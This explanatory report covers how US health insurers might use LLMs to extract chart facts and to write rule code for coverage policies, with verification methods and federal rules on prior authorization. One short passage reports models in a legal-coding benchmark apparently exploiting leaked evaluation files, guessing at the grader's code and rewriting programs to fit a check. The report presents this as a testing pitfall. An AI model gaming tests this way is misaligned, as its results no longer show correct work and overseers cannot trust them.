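*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) reports 73.3% accuracy across all document fields and 99.1% on those left after the least certain 20% were sent to people. These figures cannot describe the same set of fields, because if 73.3% of all answers are right, even a perfect threshold that keeps 80% of them would reach only about 92%. The paper's more useful finding is that an LLM can give high confidence scores to garbled text from an unreadable scan, so the threshold should also take account of how well the software recognised the characters. Confidence scores for free-text fields also tended to be too high.

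A stroke study, *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*, shows that automatic checks can miss errors. The checks flagged 107 records, of which 69 contained errors. Clinicians also examined 182 of the roughly 1,060 unflagged records and found errors in 7 (3.8%). At that rate, about 40 unflagged records would contain errors, more than a third of all the records with errors. An insurer therefore needs to check a random sample of unflagged cases as well.

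In that study, 45% of the errors came from ambiguous descriptions, 28% from complicated references to time and 18% from abbreviations such as "CA", which can mean cancer or cardiac arrest. The other 9% were true hallucinations.

Uncertainty scores can also waste reviewers' time. When Hooman and colleagues flagged 571 negative findings because the model was uncertain, only 53 (9.3%) were wrong. The scores mostly picked out notes that were hard to interpret.

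### Drift when the model changes

Code can start receiving different facts even though nobody has edited it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that a vendor's model update can change a product's behaviour without any visible change to the product's code.

*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) found that changing the model changed the main admission category on close to half of hospital discharge notes, a larger effect than rewording the prompt had. This does not establish which model was right, but an insurer that switched models could treat two identical patients differently in the same week. The study recommends fixing the model version, or running a fixed model on one's own servers, and repeating the tests after any change.

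Every insurer will eventually have to change models because vendors retire old versions. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026) suggests rechecking a sample of earlier documents at each change and recording the model, the field definitions and the date with every extraction. An insurer could keep several hundred charts with facts that clinicians have confirmed, run the new model on them, and review every difference before releasing it.

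Such a sample catches common changes but can miss rare ones. If a new model alters one answer in 200, a sample of 500 has an 8% chance of containing no altered answer. The sample also goes out of date even if the model stays the same, because charts change when, for example, a hospital adopts a new note template. The insurer therefore has to keep adding recent charts.

### Taking facts from structured records

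The alternative to extraction is to use data that is already structured. Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard from HL7, defines records called resources for storing health data. A diagnosis is a Condition resource, with a code for the disease and a status such as "confirmed", "provisional" or "refuted". If the clinician filled in the status, a program can distinguish a suspected diagnosis from a confirmed one without interpreting a sentence.

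Clinical Quality Language (CQL), also from HL7, is a language for writing medical rules that run on such data. A simplified test for diabetes might look like this:

```
define "Has confirmed type 2 diabetes":
  exists ([Condition: "Type 2 diabetes"] C
    where C.verificationStatus ~ "confirmed")
```

An auditor can trace the result to a particular record. But the test also returns "false" if the record is missing, perhaps because another clinic made the diagnosis. CQL can represent an unknown value, but the author must write the rule to use it.

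HL7's Da Vinci project has three guides that apply FHIR to prior authorization:

1. With Coverage Requirements Discovery, the doctor's software asks the insurer whether a treatment needs authorization.
2. With Documentation Templates and Rules, the insurer supplies a form, and CQL fills in whatever answers it can find in the patient's record.
3. With Prior Authorization Support, the doctor's software sends the request and receives the decision.

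CMS and the federal office for health information technology, ONC (2026), proposed requiring many insurers to use these guides from October 2027. The guides would not cover drugs under a plan's pharmacy benefit, which use separate standards from the National Council for Prescription Drug Programs. The MRI request would therefore normally be sent using FHIR, but a GLP-1 request often would not.

Structured data would supply most of the facts for the GLP-1 rule, but perhaps not the one in dispute.

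| Fact | Likely structured source | What may exist only as text |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | Condition record | A suspicion in a doctor's note |
| A1C | Laboratory result | A result faxed by an outside laboratory |
| BMI | Recorded height and weight | A weight mentioned in a letter |
| Failed step therapy | Prescriptions and pharmacy claims | Why the patient stopped the drug |

Pharmacy claims could show that the woman in the original case stopped collecting her earlier drug after six weeks. The vomiting would probably appear only in a note, so the plan would still need a person or a model to read that note.

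Structured entries can be wrong too, because staff often choose diagnosis codes for billing. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) found no supporting passage in the discharge summary for 20.6% of the codes assigned to hospital patients. Some of that evidence may be elsewhere in the chart, but an auditor who starts from the diagnosis code would have to find it.

### What still arrives as text or fax

Reasons for stopping a treatment, descriptions of symptoms and letters arguing for an exception are still mostly free text. A structured FHIR message can carry a scanned letter as an attachment, but the letter's contents remain unstructured. Some requests still arrive by fax, and MACPAC reports that states use generative AI to make the faxes searchable. MACPAC also heard that smaller, often rural, health systems struggle to afford automation.

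The chart can also be wrong before anyone extracts facts from it. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a study of 356 notes that AI drafted from conversations between clinicians and patients. Reviewers found omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%. If such a draft leaves out the vomiting and the doctor signs it, every link from the coverage decision will lead to a real page that lacks the fact the patient needs. She would have to ask the doctor to correct the chart before an appeal could succeed on that point.

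## How can one show that AI-written code follows the coverage policy?

A program with correct facts can still make a wrong decision if its code misstates the policy. Policy fidelity is the degree to which code gives the results the written policy requires. Nobody can judge it from the code alone, because the code contains only one reading of the policy, which may be wrong.

The MRI program may not follow the coverage policy. The plan covers the scan after at least six weeks of treatment, and the program counts the weeks from the first session to the date of the request. A man who went to physical therapy only once would therefore qualify six weeks later. The plan's wording could mean that, or it could mean six weeks of regular sessions. An LLM, like a programmer, has to choose one meaning when it writes the code, and a replay would repeat that choice without showing whether it was wrong.

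### One row for each clause

A traceability matrix is a table that links each clause of a policy to the rule that carries it out, the tests for that rule, and the person who approved the reading. Three rows for the MRI policy might look like this:

| Policy clause | Rule in the code | Test cases and expected results | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 At least six weeks of treatment | Line 6, `weeks >= 6`, counted from the first session | First session 2 March: request on 12 April, criteria not met; request on 13 April, approve | Medical director, 3 December 2025 |
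| 2.2 No minimum treatment with a warning symptom | Line 4, `if flag` | New leg weakness, no treatment: approve | Medical director, 3 December 2025 |
| 2.3 Only listed treatments count | Table of treatments, version 12 | Six weeks of massage alone: criteria not met | None recorded |

An auditor who starts from the clauses can find any that the code omits, which a slice of the program cannot reveal. Starting from the code, an auditor can find code that the specification did not require, such as the A1C check in the GLP-1 listing. In the third row, the gap is instead that nobody has approved the current list of treatments.

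Each row should contain only one condition. A policy sentence may contain two conditions and an exception, and a single row for all three could hide that one is missing. A clause that calls for judgement, such as "when medically appropriate", also needs a row, but its rule should send the case to a clinician.

A complete matrix can still contain a wrong reading of the policy. But the first row shows that the program counts from the first session, so the medical director has at least seen that choice and can reject it.

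### Keeping policy and code side by side

If the matrix is a separate document, people forget to update it. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a programming language that reduces this problem by following the structure of the law, so that each legal paragraph has its own piece of code. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that this is meant to let lawyers check each line of code against the text beside it.

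Catala also handles exceptions as legal texts do, stating them after the general rule. Section 121 of the US tax code, the main example in the 2021 paper, exempts up to $250,000 of the profit people make from selling their home. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples, and another denies the exemption to anyone who has used it in the past two years. A programmer usually has to reverse this order and test for the special cases before applying the general rule.

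The logic behind Catala, called prioritised default logic, keeps the general rule first. Each default has a precondition, a conclusion and a set of exceptions that block the conclusion. Where several defaults could apply at once, an order of priority settles which one wins. In a simplified notation, part of the MRI policy would look like this:

```
Clause 2.0  The plan does not cover the scan except as stated below.
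            result = "criteria not met"

Clause 2.1  The plan covers the scan after at least six weeks of treatment.
            exception to 2.0, if weeks >= 6:
            result = "approve"

Clause 2.4  The plan does not cover a second scan within 90 days.
            exception to 2.1, if days since last scan < 90:
            result = "criteria not met"
```

To add clause 2.4, the author writes one exception beside its text and leaves the other clauses unchanged. The author must also decide whether clause 2.4 overrides the warning-symptom clause, a question easy to miss in a long chain of if-then tests.

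Before writing any rules, a Catala author lists every input the law refers to, including those the text leaves implicit. The author must also specify how to interpret a period such as "two years". For the MRI policy, that would be a good time to ask what "six weeks of treatment" means.

The finished Catala program is translated into ordinary programming languages. Merigoux and colleagues used F*, software that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the core steps of this translation are correct. While coding the rules for French family benefits, they found a bug in the official implementation. The French public finance administration has since used Catala for parts of its tax law, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*.

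Catala is meant for laws that work like calculations, such as taxes and pensions, which generally require no judgement. Many coverage policies are only partly like that. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, measured the difference between calculation and judgement on 7,845 decisions by German health insurers. German hospitals need a minimum number of cases to keep their entitlement to certain procedures, but a hospital's own forecast is enough unless the insurers have "justified substantial doubts" about it.

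A program that compared the number of cases with the threshold agreed with the insurers in 89.8% of decisions and found 85% of the refusals. A program that always answered "entitled" would have agreed in 91.7% of decisions but missed every refusal. Depending on the year, between 34% and 71% of the hospital sites below the threshold with no formal exception kept their entitlement. Bae concludes that code can express the presumption and the procedure but cannot determine whether a doubt is justified.

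### What went wrong when LLMs wrote the rules

Researchers at Georgetown University, including some at its Beeck Center, tested GPT-4o on the rules for public benefits. Their report, Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, appeared in March 2025, so its error rates are out of date, but the kinds of mistake it found are still useful to know.

In one experiment, the model filled in a template of rules for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, in three states. It got none of the income or asset limits right from memory, but got almost everything right when given excerpts from the states' manuals. One exception was how long Georgia approves benefits for. The relevant passage was missing from the document collection, and the model supplied a wrong value instead of leaving the field empty.

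In another experiment, GPT-4o wrote a program to determine who in Georgia must register for work to receive SNAP. The researchers tried three methods:

- With a short prompt, the model wrote code that used a person's school status without ever asking for it, so the program stopped with an error.
- With detailed instructions, it wrote the best of the three programs, but the results were only partly correct.
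- In the third method, the model summarised the policy, turned the summary into an outline, and turned the outline into code. The program did not run.

The third method lost details at each step. The summary included the rule that people aged 51 to 59 must register, but left out the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or care for a child under six. The outline then exempted every carer, whoever they cared for. Compiled AI also turns the policy into a specification before generating code, so an insurer has to check the specification against the policy as well as the code against the specification.

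Code can also have correct syntax and still be wrong. In *Agentic Generation of Structured Clinical Specifications for Digital Healthcare Services*, Guindani, Camilli and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash turn medical guidelines into decision trees for adjusting equipment as a patient's condition changes. Half of the 80 trees were for ventilators and half for anaesthetic pumps. After up to three attempts, 78 trees (97.5%) had correct syntax.

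Physicians judged the trees less favourably, giving a score of at least 4 out of 5 to the actions in 60% of the trees and to the conditions that trigger those actions in 46%. On average, the ventilator trees scored 3.6 to 3.9 and the anaesthetic trees 2.4 to 2.7. Only two physicians took part, and each rated a different half of the trees, so their ratings cannot be compared for agreement.

Guindani and colleagues also tried the 40 ventilator trees on a simulated patient. In 25 cases (62.5%), the tree brought at least as many of five vital signs into a safe range as a physician did. This result does not measure fidelity, since a tree could stabilise the patient while departing from the guideline. They want a formal clinical validation before anyone uses such trees in care.

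The task also gets harder as more rules interact. In *From Natural Language to Interpretable Code*, Chen, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) asked three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write programs for allocating and reallocating beds, dispatching ambulances and sorting patients by urgency. All three met the constraints on simple tasks such as bed management. Their performance differed when a program had to balance several constraints, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's code was the most reliable on those tasks.

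The experiment closest to health insurance comes partly from Optum AI. In *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*, Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal (2026) used GPT-4.1 to turn seven plans' coverage documents into if-then rules. The rules determine whether a plan covers a type of procedure, not whether a particular patient needs it, and people still make the decision.

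| Method | Agreement with human decisions |
|---|---|
| Rules written by GPT-4.1 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 answering directly from the whole document | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 answering directly from the relevant passages | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini or o3 answering directly from the relevant passages | 94% |

The readable rules were more accurate than a model that had to read the whole document, but less accurate than models that received only the relevant passages. In 73.5% of the errors, the LLM left a relevant property of the procedure out of the rule, often one near the end of a long list. In the rest, it did not write enough rules to cover the case.

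The test is also weak evidence about exclusions. Pokharel and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.93 for the rules, a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases. If the score refers to "covered" answers, as seems likely, correct "not covered" answers made up at most about a tenth of the total. To use such rules for denials, a plan would need a test set with many more excluded procedures.

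Newer models still need to be given the right text. Bae asked four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, to write programs that determine whether a Korean company counted as a small or medium enterprise on a given date. Korea changed the criteria in 2015, but a transitional clause let existing small companies keep their status until 31 March 2018. Bae compared the results with the companies' own disclosures. For companies under the transitional clause in 2015, Opus 5.5's programs agreed with the disclosures 93.5% of the time when the model was given the clause and 34.8% when it was given only the main provisions.

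### What each check can catch

Trooskens and colleagues' accuracy check compares results with known answers. An insurer can combine this with other checks, which find different errors.

| Check | What it is good at finding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Worked cases with known answers | A misreading that the person who wrote the answers did not share | Conditions that no case includes |
| Boundary tests | "More than six" in place of "at least six" | A threshold that the tester has also misread |
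| Human code review | A missing exception or an odd choice of input | Code that looks plausible |
| Formal proof | Any departure from a formal specification | A mistake in the specification |

Software can produce many of the test inputs. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that runs a Catala program, records the conditions that determine its path through the code, and finds inputs that would make it follow a different path. On code for real French and US laws, the tool generated hundreds of thousands of distinct test cases in under seven hours of computing time. People still have to supply the correct answers, so the insurer would select a few cases for each path.

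### Tests that share the misreading

If an LLM writes both the code and the tests, the tests can repeat its misreading of the policy. Suppose the MRI policy means six weeks of regular sessions, but the LLM misreads it as six weeks since the first session. It writes code that counts from the first session, and a test in which a man who began on 2 March qualifies on 13 April. The test passes, as would a hundred others like it, because none of them checks how often the man attended.

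Two separate translations of a text can also agree and both be wrong. *Time as Structure* (2026) describes a system that extracts dates and deadlines from legal documents and has an LLM write a Catala program to recalculate them. Comparing the results revealed one duration that the system had misread because of scanning errors. But the comparison would not reveal a misread date that appears in both versions.

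Bae's study shows how much a shared reading of the rules can inflate the results. Bae, who is not a lawyer, wrote a program from the Korean rules and used it as one answer key and the companies' 10,901 disclosures as the other. Given the right provisions, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote programs that matched Bae's program 98.9% of the time but matched the disclosures only 89.0% of the time. Bae's own program matched the disclosures 89.1% of the time.

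An insurer that compared the model's code only with one analyst's answers would have reported a figure near 99%. Misreadings probably explain only part of the gap. In a sample of the remaining disagreements, about a third seemed to come from ownership rules that Bae had left out, and about a quarter from events before the data began. Companies can also misstate their own status.

For a coverage policy, the best independent answers might come from decisions that outside reviewers made on appeal, or from clinicians who read the policy without seeing the code. These answers need checking too. Bae had to correct about 2% of the disclosure labels, and the corrections changed the split between two readings of the transitional clause from almost even (104 to 113) to 59 to 130.

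The model also must not see the expected answers. Bae discarded a first round of tests after finding names of evaluation files in 33 of 78 logs. In that round, every program the model wrote without any legal text contained the correct revenue limit. Once Bae isolated the model, the share fell to 60%. In a later test, one model's working notes included guesses about the code the benchmark's author might have written.

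An insurer could find many ambiguous clauses in its policy by comparing two or three models' translations of it into code. Bae cites work in which software finds the inputs on which several LLM translations of an EU law give different results. The insurer could do the same and send each such case to the people who wrote the policy. However, models can share a misreading of a policy, just as they can of a chart.

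### What a proof proves

A formal proof covers every possible input, including ones nobody thought to test. For the MRI rule, with *w* for full weeks of treatment and *s* for a warning symptom, the specification would be:

program(w, s) = "approve" if and only if s is true or w ≥ 6

Running the program on all 106 combinations of weeks and symptom is enough to prove that it follows the policy. Programs with dates, amounts of money or loops need proof software, which analyzes all the possible inputs at once.

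Suppose the LLM misread "at least six weeks" as "more than six weeks" and wrote both the specification and the code. Both would contain w > 6, so the proof would succeed, but the plan would turn down every patient without a warning symptom who had exactly six weeks of treatment. No proof can compare the formula with the policy, because the policy is in English. The proofs behind Catala have the same limit, since they cover the translation from Catala into other languages but not the earlier step from the law into Catala.

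Proofs of simpler properties may be more useful, because a clinician can judge them without reading a formula. For example, a proof could show that an extra week of treatment never turns an approval into a denial. Bae used test inputs to check similar properties, including that having more cases never makes a hospital lose its entitlement. But a property can also assume a disputed interpretation. One of Bae's did this with the Korean transitional clause, and the models rewrote their programs to match it.

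### How well do reviewers catch errors?

There is little direct evidence on how often people notice when AI-written code misstates a policy, but one small study gives cause for concern. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an LLM translated four short statements into formal rules. In an earlier warm-up, it had used a function that did not exist, but that first error was easy to catch because the code would not run.

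Three of the four later translations were wrong, but they ran, looked plausible and were accepted as correct. In one, the check was true regardless of the facts. Another, about the distance between a satellite and the International Space Station, measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude. The researchers noticed these errors only while preparing the paper, even though they were looking for such mistakes and the rules were much shorter than a typical coverage policy. Four statements are far too few to estimate an error rate.

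Reviewers may also disagree about what the policy text means. Bae cites a study in which legally trained people turned the Australian Copyright Act into code and produced different results unless they had first agreed on the key terms. An insurer should therefore settle what terms such as "treatment" and "failure" mean before anyone reviews the code.

Reading the code alone is probably not enough. The Wolfram study found that such errors are discovered only when someone runs tests for which the right and wrong readings give different results, and compares the output with the correct answer. For the MRI rule, the reviewer could write down the correct result for the man who attended once before running the program.

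An insurer can also measure its own reviewers by planting errors in the code. Suppose they find 12 of 15 planted errors, or 80%, along with 4 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the estimated number of real errors is:

4 / 0.8 = 5

One real error probably remains. The true number may be higher, because planted errors tend to be more obvious than a subtle misreading.

### Who or what wrote each line?

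Code provenance is the record of who or what wrote each part of a program, from which instructions, and who approved it. When an auditor finds a misreading of the coverage policy, this record helps show whether the error came from the policy owner's instructions, the model, or a later edit by a programmer.

Two recent proposals cover parts of this record. *Agent Trace* (2026), from the AI coding tool company Cursor, is an open format for labelling lines of code as written by a person, an AI model, both or an unknown author. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for the whole exchange with an AI agent, including prompts, answers, tool use and any reasoning the model wrote out. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

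| What an auditor would ask | Agent Trace | IETF draft |
|---|---|---|
| Which lines did AI write? | Yes, by file and line number | Included in the format |
| Which model wrote them? | Optional | Yes, but may be "unknown" |
| What were the instructions? | Optional link to the conversation | The conversation itself |
| Has anyone altered the record? | No signature | Digital signature available |
| Which policy clause does the code carry out? | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
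| Who approved it? | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |

Agent Trace does not assess the code's quality and leaves storage to each user. Its shortest valid example records only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file, with no model, conversation or saved version of the code. An insurer would have to make the optional fields compulsory. It should also keep its own copy of each conversation, since a link to a vendor's website may stop working long before anyone disputes a decision.

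The IETF draft, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, records more but is less mature. Its first version is labelled a work in progress, and a second has followed. *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026), an earlier working text, notes that nobody had yet tested on real data the part that links conversations to lines of code. It also compares five coding tools and reports that Cursor's logs had no timestamps or model names.

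According to slides for an IETF meeting, cryptographic proof will show that the recorded behaviour matches what happened. A signature or hash chain alone cannot prove this, because the record may already have been incomplete or wrong when someone signed or hashed it.

Both formats allow extra fields, so an insurer could add the clause number and the approver from its traceability matrix. An auditor could then trace a line of code to the policy text, the instructions to the model and the person who accepted the result.

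### Following one amendment

Suppose the plan raises its treatment requirement from six weeks to eight on 1 January 2027, but patients who began treatment before that date still need only six. Such exceptions are easy to overlook, and Bae's results suggest that they matter. In Korea, adding the transitional clause and a related limit on repeated grace periods to the program raised its agreement with the disclosures from 83–86% to 89–90% in the years when the clause applied. Using the revenue limits from the wrong year barely changed overall agreement.

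The change could proceed like this:

1. **Policy.** The policy owner publishes version 8 and confirms that "began treatment" means the date of the first session.
2. **Matrix.** An analyst changes the row for clause 2.1 and adds a row for the transitional clause.
3. **Expected answers.** Clinicians write new test cases from the policy text before anyone generates code. A patient who began on 31 December and asks for a scan seven weeks later, on 18 February, should get approval. One who began on 1 January and asks on 19 February does not meet the criteria.
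4. **Regeneration.** The LLM receives the old code and the new text, but not the expected answers. The insurer saves the conversation and the model version.
5. **Comparison.** The old and new programs run on every combination of weeks, warning symptom, and treatment begun before or after the change, 212 cases in all.
6. **Approval.** The medical director reviews the differences and signs both rows of the matrix.
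7. **Release.** The new program takes effect on 1 January. The insurer keeps the old one to replay earlier decisions.

The two results that change in a plain increase from six weeks to eight should also change here, but only for patients who began treatment after the change. If the LLM left out the transitional clause, four results would change.

A program can also pass a test for the wrong reason. In Bae's study, one model was not given the transitional clause but applied a different rule, a three-year grace period, to the same companies. Its answers matched until 2017 and then began to differ. Tests for an amendment should therefore include dates well after the change.

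Real requests cannot test the new threshold before 12 February, because nobody who begins treatment on or after 1 January will have reached six weeks by then. Until that date, the old and new programs will give the same answer for every patient. The insurer should sample decisions from mid-February onwards, when the first patients with six or seven weeks of treatment will fall under the new rule.

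## What must an insurer be able to show about a coverage decision?

In the United States, the rules for a denial depend on who pays for the patient's care. The man who asked for an MRI scan after five weeks of physical therapy could have any of five common kinds of coverage, and federal rules would treat his denial differently under each.

| His coverage | Who must make a medical denial | Specific reason required? | Usual deadline |
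|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Someone with relevant medical expertise | Yes | 7 days |
| Medicaid through a managed care plan | "An individual" with appropriate expertise | Yes | 7 days |
| Medicaid directly from the state (fee-for-service) | No specific federal rule | Yes | 7 days |
| A plan from the federal insurance exchange | No specific federal rule for the first decision | Yes | 15 days |
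| An employer plan that pays its own claims | No specific federal rule for the first decision | Yes | 15 days |

These rules neither require an insurer to use fixed code nor forbid it. They mostly regulate the decision, whatever software the insurer used to reach it.

### Medicare Advantage and the individual patient

Medicare Advantage has the most detailed federal guidance on software. In its February 2024 memo, CMS lists what a plan must consider when it decides whether care is medically necessary:

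- Medicare's coverage criteria, and the plan's own criteria where the rules allow them
- Whether the care is reasonable and necessary under the Medicare statute
- The patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes
- The views of the plan's medical director, where appropriate

The third item is the individual-circumstances rule. According to CMS, software breaks this rule if it determines coverage from a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, the doctor's recommendations or notes, so a predicted length of stay alone cannot justify ending a patient's care.

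CMS also says that a plan should use a software tool only to ensure that coverage decisions follow the criteria the plan has posted publicly. CMS adds that a plan cannot use AI to shift those criteria over time, because posted criteria are "static and unchanging".

This part of the memo is easier to satisfy with fixed code. A plan can show that the MRI program and its posted policy both require six weeks of treatment, and that the program did not change between January and June. Both would be harder to prove for a plan that has an LLM decide each case, especially after a vendor's update. But the memo does not ban LLMs or require deterministic software, so a plan could try to prove that a model follows the posted policy by testing it on a large sample of cases.

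A plan can still revise "static" criteria, but it has to change the posted policy and the code together. If the plan posts an eight-week requirement on 1 January but releases the new code in March, it will apply the wrong criteria for two months, however well it logs each decision.

### Where the memo constrains fixed code

The individual-circumstances rule also limits what fixed code can do alone. The MRI program reads two facts and ignores the rest of the chart, including the doctor's reasons for ordering the scan. Those two facts are enough to approve a patient who meets the criteria, but not to deny a scan to the woman who could not start physical therapy because she had just had heart surgery.

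For hospital admissions, CMS states that algorithms or AI alone cannot be the basis for a denial. Its description of algorithms includes if-then flow charts, so a plan cannot avoid this limit by removing the AI model and relying on a flow chart.

A second problem is that code may contain criteria the plan never posted. Suppose the public policy requires "six weeks of treatment", but the program's lookup table leaves out home exercise. A patient who exercised at home for six weeks would fail a requirement she had no way to read. CMS warns about unposted criteria when discussing predictive tools, but whatever tool a plan uses, it may deny basic benefits only on criteria that the regulation allows. Even a programmer's small choice about how to count weeks could therefore create a legal problem.

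The posted criterion may itself be unlawful. A plan that adds its own criteria where Medicare's are incomplete must support them with widely used treatment guidelines or clinical literature. It must also show publicly that the criteria's clinical benefits are highly likely to outweigh any harms, including harm from delayed care. In CMS's example, a plan could restrict the use of gadolinium, an MRI contrast agent, in patients with a known hypersensitivity to it, but should not apply the restriction to everyone whose doctor orders an MRI.

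A Medicare Advantage plan that uses a commercial set of criteria has to cite the guidelines or studies behind the criteria, not just name the set. A plan with a six-week rule would therefore need one more column in its traceability matrix, for the evidence behind each clause.

Some Medicare criteria are local coverage determinations, which apply only in certain areas. If a plan uses one from outside its own area, CMS treats it as the plan's internal criterion, and the plan takes on all the duties that apply to internal criteria. A program that serves several regions therefore needs the patient's location as an input.

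In the preamble to a later rule, CMS describes other Medicare Advantage requirements that a short program could easily miss. In plans with a provider network, an approval must last as long as the care is medically necessary. A patient who changes plans during a course of treatment must get a transition period of at least 90 days. Each of these requirements needs its own test cases. Every plan that uses prior authorization must also have a committee review its policies each year. CMS does not mention reviewing code, but a committee that saw only the policy could approve a six-week rule without learning how the program counts the weeks.

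### Who has to prove what

Only someone with relevant medical expertise may make a Medicare Advantage plan's denial on medical grounds. To show that such a person made the decision, the plan should record what the reviewer read as well as who signed. A signature added seconds after a summary appeared on screen is poor evidence that anyone considered the patient's notes.

The plan's burden is heaviest when it stops covering care in a skilled nursing facility, a rehabilitation facility or the patient's home. According to CMS, the plan must prove in the fast-track appeal that ending coverage is correct. It must also give a specific and detailed explanation, including the criteria it applied.

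Before ending the care, the plan must reassess the patient's condition. It needs evidence that this patient no longer requires the care. A complete log of a length-of-stay prediction would be evidence only that the model made the prediction.

Under 42 CFR 422.504, Medicare Advantage plans must generally keep their records for ten years, and federal auditors can inspect them. The records must be good enough for CMS to evaluate the quality, appropriateness and timeliness of services. The regulation does not list program builds, prompts or model outputs, but a plan that has to defend a 2026 denial in 2035 will probably want all three.

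CMS pays plans more for patients with more serious diagnoses, so its payment auditors take a sample of patients and check whether the medical records support the diagnoses. In these audits, the plan must trace a diagnosis to the patient's chart, and the coverage rule hardly matters.

If a model records suspected diabetes as confirmed, the plan may approve a drug that its policy does not cover. If the plan also submits that diagnosis to CMS, it may receive money it is not entitled to. Plans should therefore check extracted diagnoses separately before using them for payment.

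### A specific reason for every denial

Federal rules on denial reasons and deadlines varied considerably between programmes until a recent rule, CMS-0057-F, made them more uniform. CMS (2024) applies it to Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP) and insurers selling plans on the federal exchange. It does not cover traditional Medicare, employer plans or plans on state-run exchanges, according to Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*.

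Since 2026, these payers have had to give the doctor a specific reason whenever they deny a prior authorization request. CMS declined to define "specific reason", but according to Manatt, the examples in the preamble include the plan provision behind the denial, a citation to the coverage criteria, and an explanation of why the service is not necessary. McDermott+'s *CMS Releases Advancing Interoperability and Improving Prior Authorization Processes Final Rule* (2024) summarises the test as whether the doctor can understand why the plan denied the request and how to resubmit or appeal.

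"Does not meet criteria" would be hard to defend under that test. A better letter about the MRI scan would explain that:

- The plan covers the scan after six weeks of treatment, or sooner if the patient has a warning symptom.
- His records show treatment from 2 March, five weeks before the request, and no warning symptom.
- Evidence of earlier treatment or of a warning symptom could change the decision.

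Fixed code makes a letter explaining a denial easier to write because a programmer can attach a separate reason to each branch. But the clinician who reviews the case may deny it for a different reason from the program's. The letter then has to give the clinician's reason, so the software should not send its own text automatically.

The rule also requires Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and CHIP payers to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven calendar days. CMS and ONC note that an extension of up to 14 days is possible in some circumstances. Exchange plans still have 15 days for ordinary requests. One managed care plan told MACPAC that plans might struggle to meet the deadlines without advances in automation.

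Payers must also publish yearly figures on prior authorization, and the first were due by 31 March 2026. The figures include approval and denial rates, decision times and appeal results, according to *Payers’ prior authorization denial rates go public* in Becker's Payer Issues. Medicare Advantage plans report one set of figures for each contract with CMS, so the figures are a weak check on software.

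Suppose a contract receives 100,000 requests a year and the plan denies 8,000 of them, or 8%. If a coding error in the MRI rule adds 200 wrong denials, the published rate rises to 8.2%, a change that nobody outside the plan is likely to notice.

CMS-0057-F also does not govern which clinical criteria plans use or how appeals work, as KFF's *Final Prior Authorization Rules Look to Streamline the Process, but Issues Remain* explains. A plan could meet every deadline and give a precise reason each time while using bad criteria.

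### Electronic requests from January 2027

From 1 January 2027, most of the payers covered by CMS-0057-F must accept prior authorization requests through a standard connection between computer systems, called an application programming interface (API). CMS's *Prior Authorization API* lists the three permitted responses:

1. Approve the request and state when the approval ends.
2. Deny it and give a specific reason.
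3. Ask for the further information needed to make a decision.

The third response suits a program that can mark a fact as unknown, because the program can request that fact from the doctor before anyone considers a denial.

Many payers will probably miss the deadline for electronic prior authorization. In a survey released in November, about six weeks before the deadline, only one payer in ten was completely ready (Heath, 2026, *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline*).

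### The proposal on drugs

CMS-0057-F does not apply to drugs, so it would not have helped the woman whose GLP-1 request "does not meet criteria". In April 2026, CMS proposed extending many of that rule's requirements to drugs (CMS, 2026). Public comments were open until 15 June, and on a web page last changed on 21 September 2026, CMS still described the new rule as proposed.

If CMS adopts the proposal unchanged, Medicaid and CHIP programmes, their managed care plans and federal exchange plans will have to give doctors a specific reason for every drug denial from 1 October 2027. Exchange plans would have 72 hours to answer ordinary drug requests and 24 hours for urgent ones. The requirement to give specific denial reasons would not cover Medicare Advantage plans, because separate Medicare rules govern their pharmacy benefits.

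CMS also asked for ideas on simplifying step therapy, the requirement at issue in the GLP-1 case. If the plan gave a specific reason, the woman's doctor would know that it had found no failed earlier treatment and could point to the note about vomiting.

### Medicaid

Federal Medicaid rules do not mention automation in prior authorization. In managed care, "an individual" with appropriate expertise must make any decision to deny a request or approve less than the doctor asked for. "Individual" implies a person, but MACPAC points out that the regulation does not explicitly bar software from issuing a denial. Fee-for-service Medicaid has no equivalent requirement.

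On 7 May 2026, the commission voted 17–0 for each of four recommendations:

1. CMS should issue guidance that a person with appropriate expertise must authorise every medical denial in managed care, including those that software proposes. Each denial must rest on the individual patient's needs.
2. CMS should amend the fee-for-service rules to require the same kind of expert decision.
3. CMS should explain how states can use their existing oversight powers to monitor managed care plans' automation.
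4. States should require plans, through their contracts, to disclose how they use automation and how they test and oversee it.

These recommendations are advisory. MACPAC counts rules-based algorithms as automation, so all four would apply to a program that an LLM wrote, even if the program contains no model. Under the first two, the MRI program could still approve some requests and send the rest to a clinician.

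Current oversight is limited. None of the people MACPAC interviewed could name a formal state system for monitoring automation in Medicaid prior authorization. Some said a state might notice a plan's software only if the plan's denial figures changed visibly. States must hire outside organisations to review their plans, but these reviewers do not have to assess whether denials were clinically appropriate.

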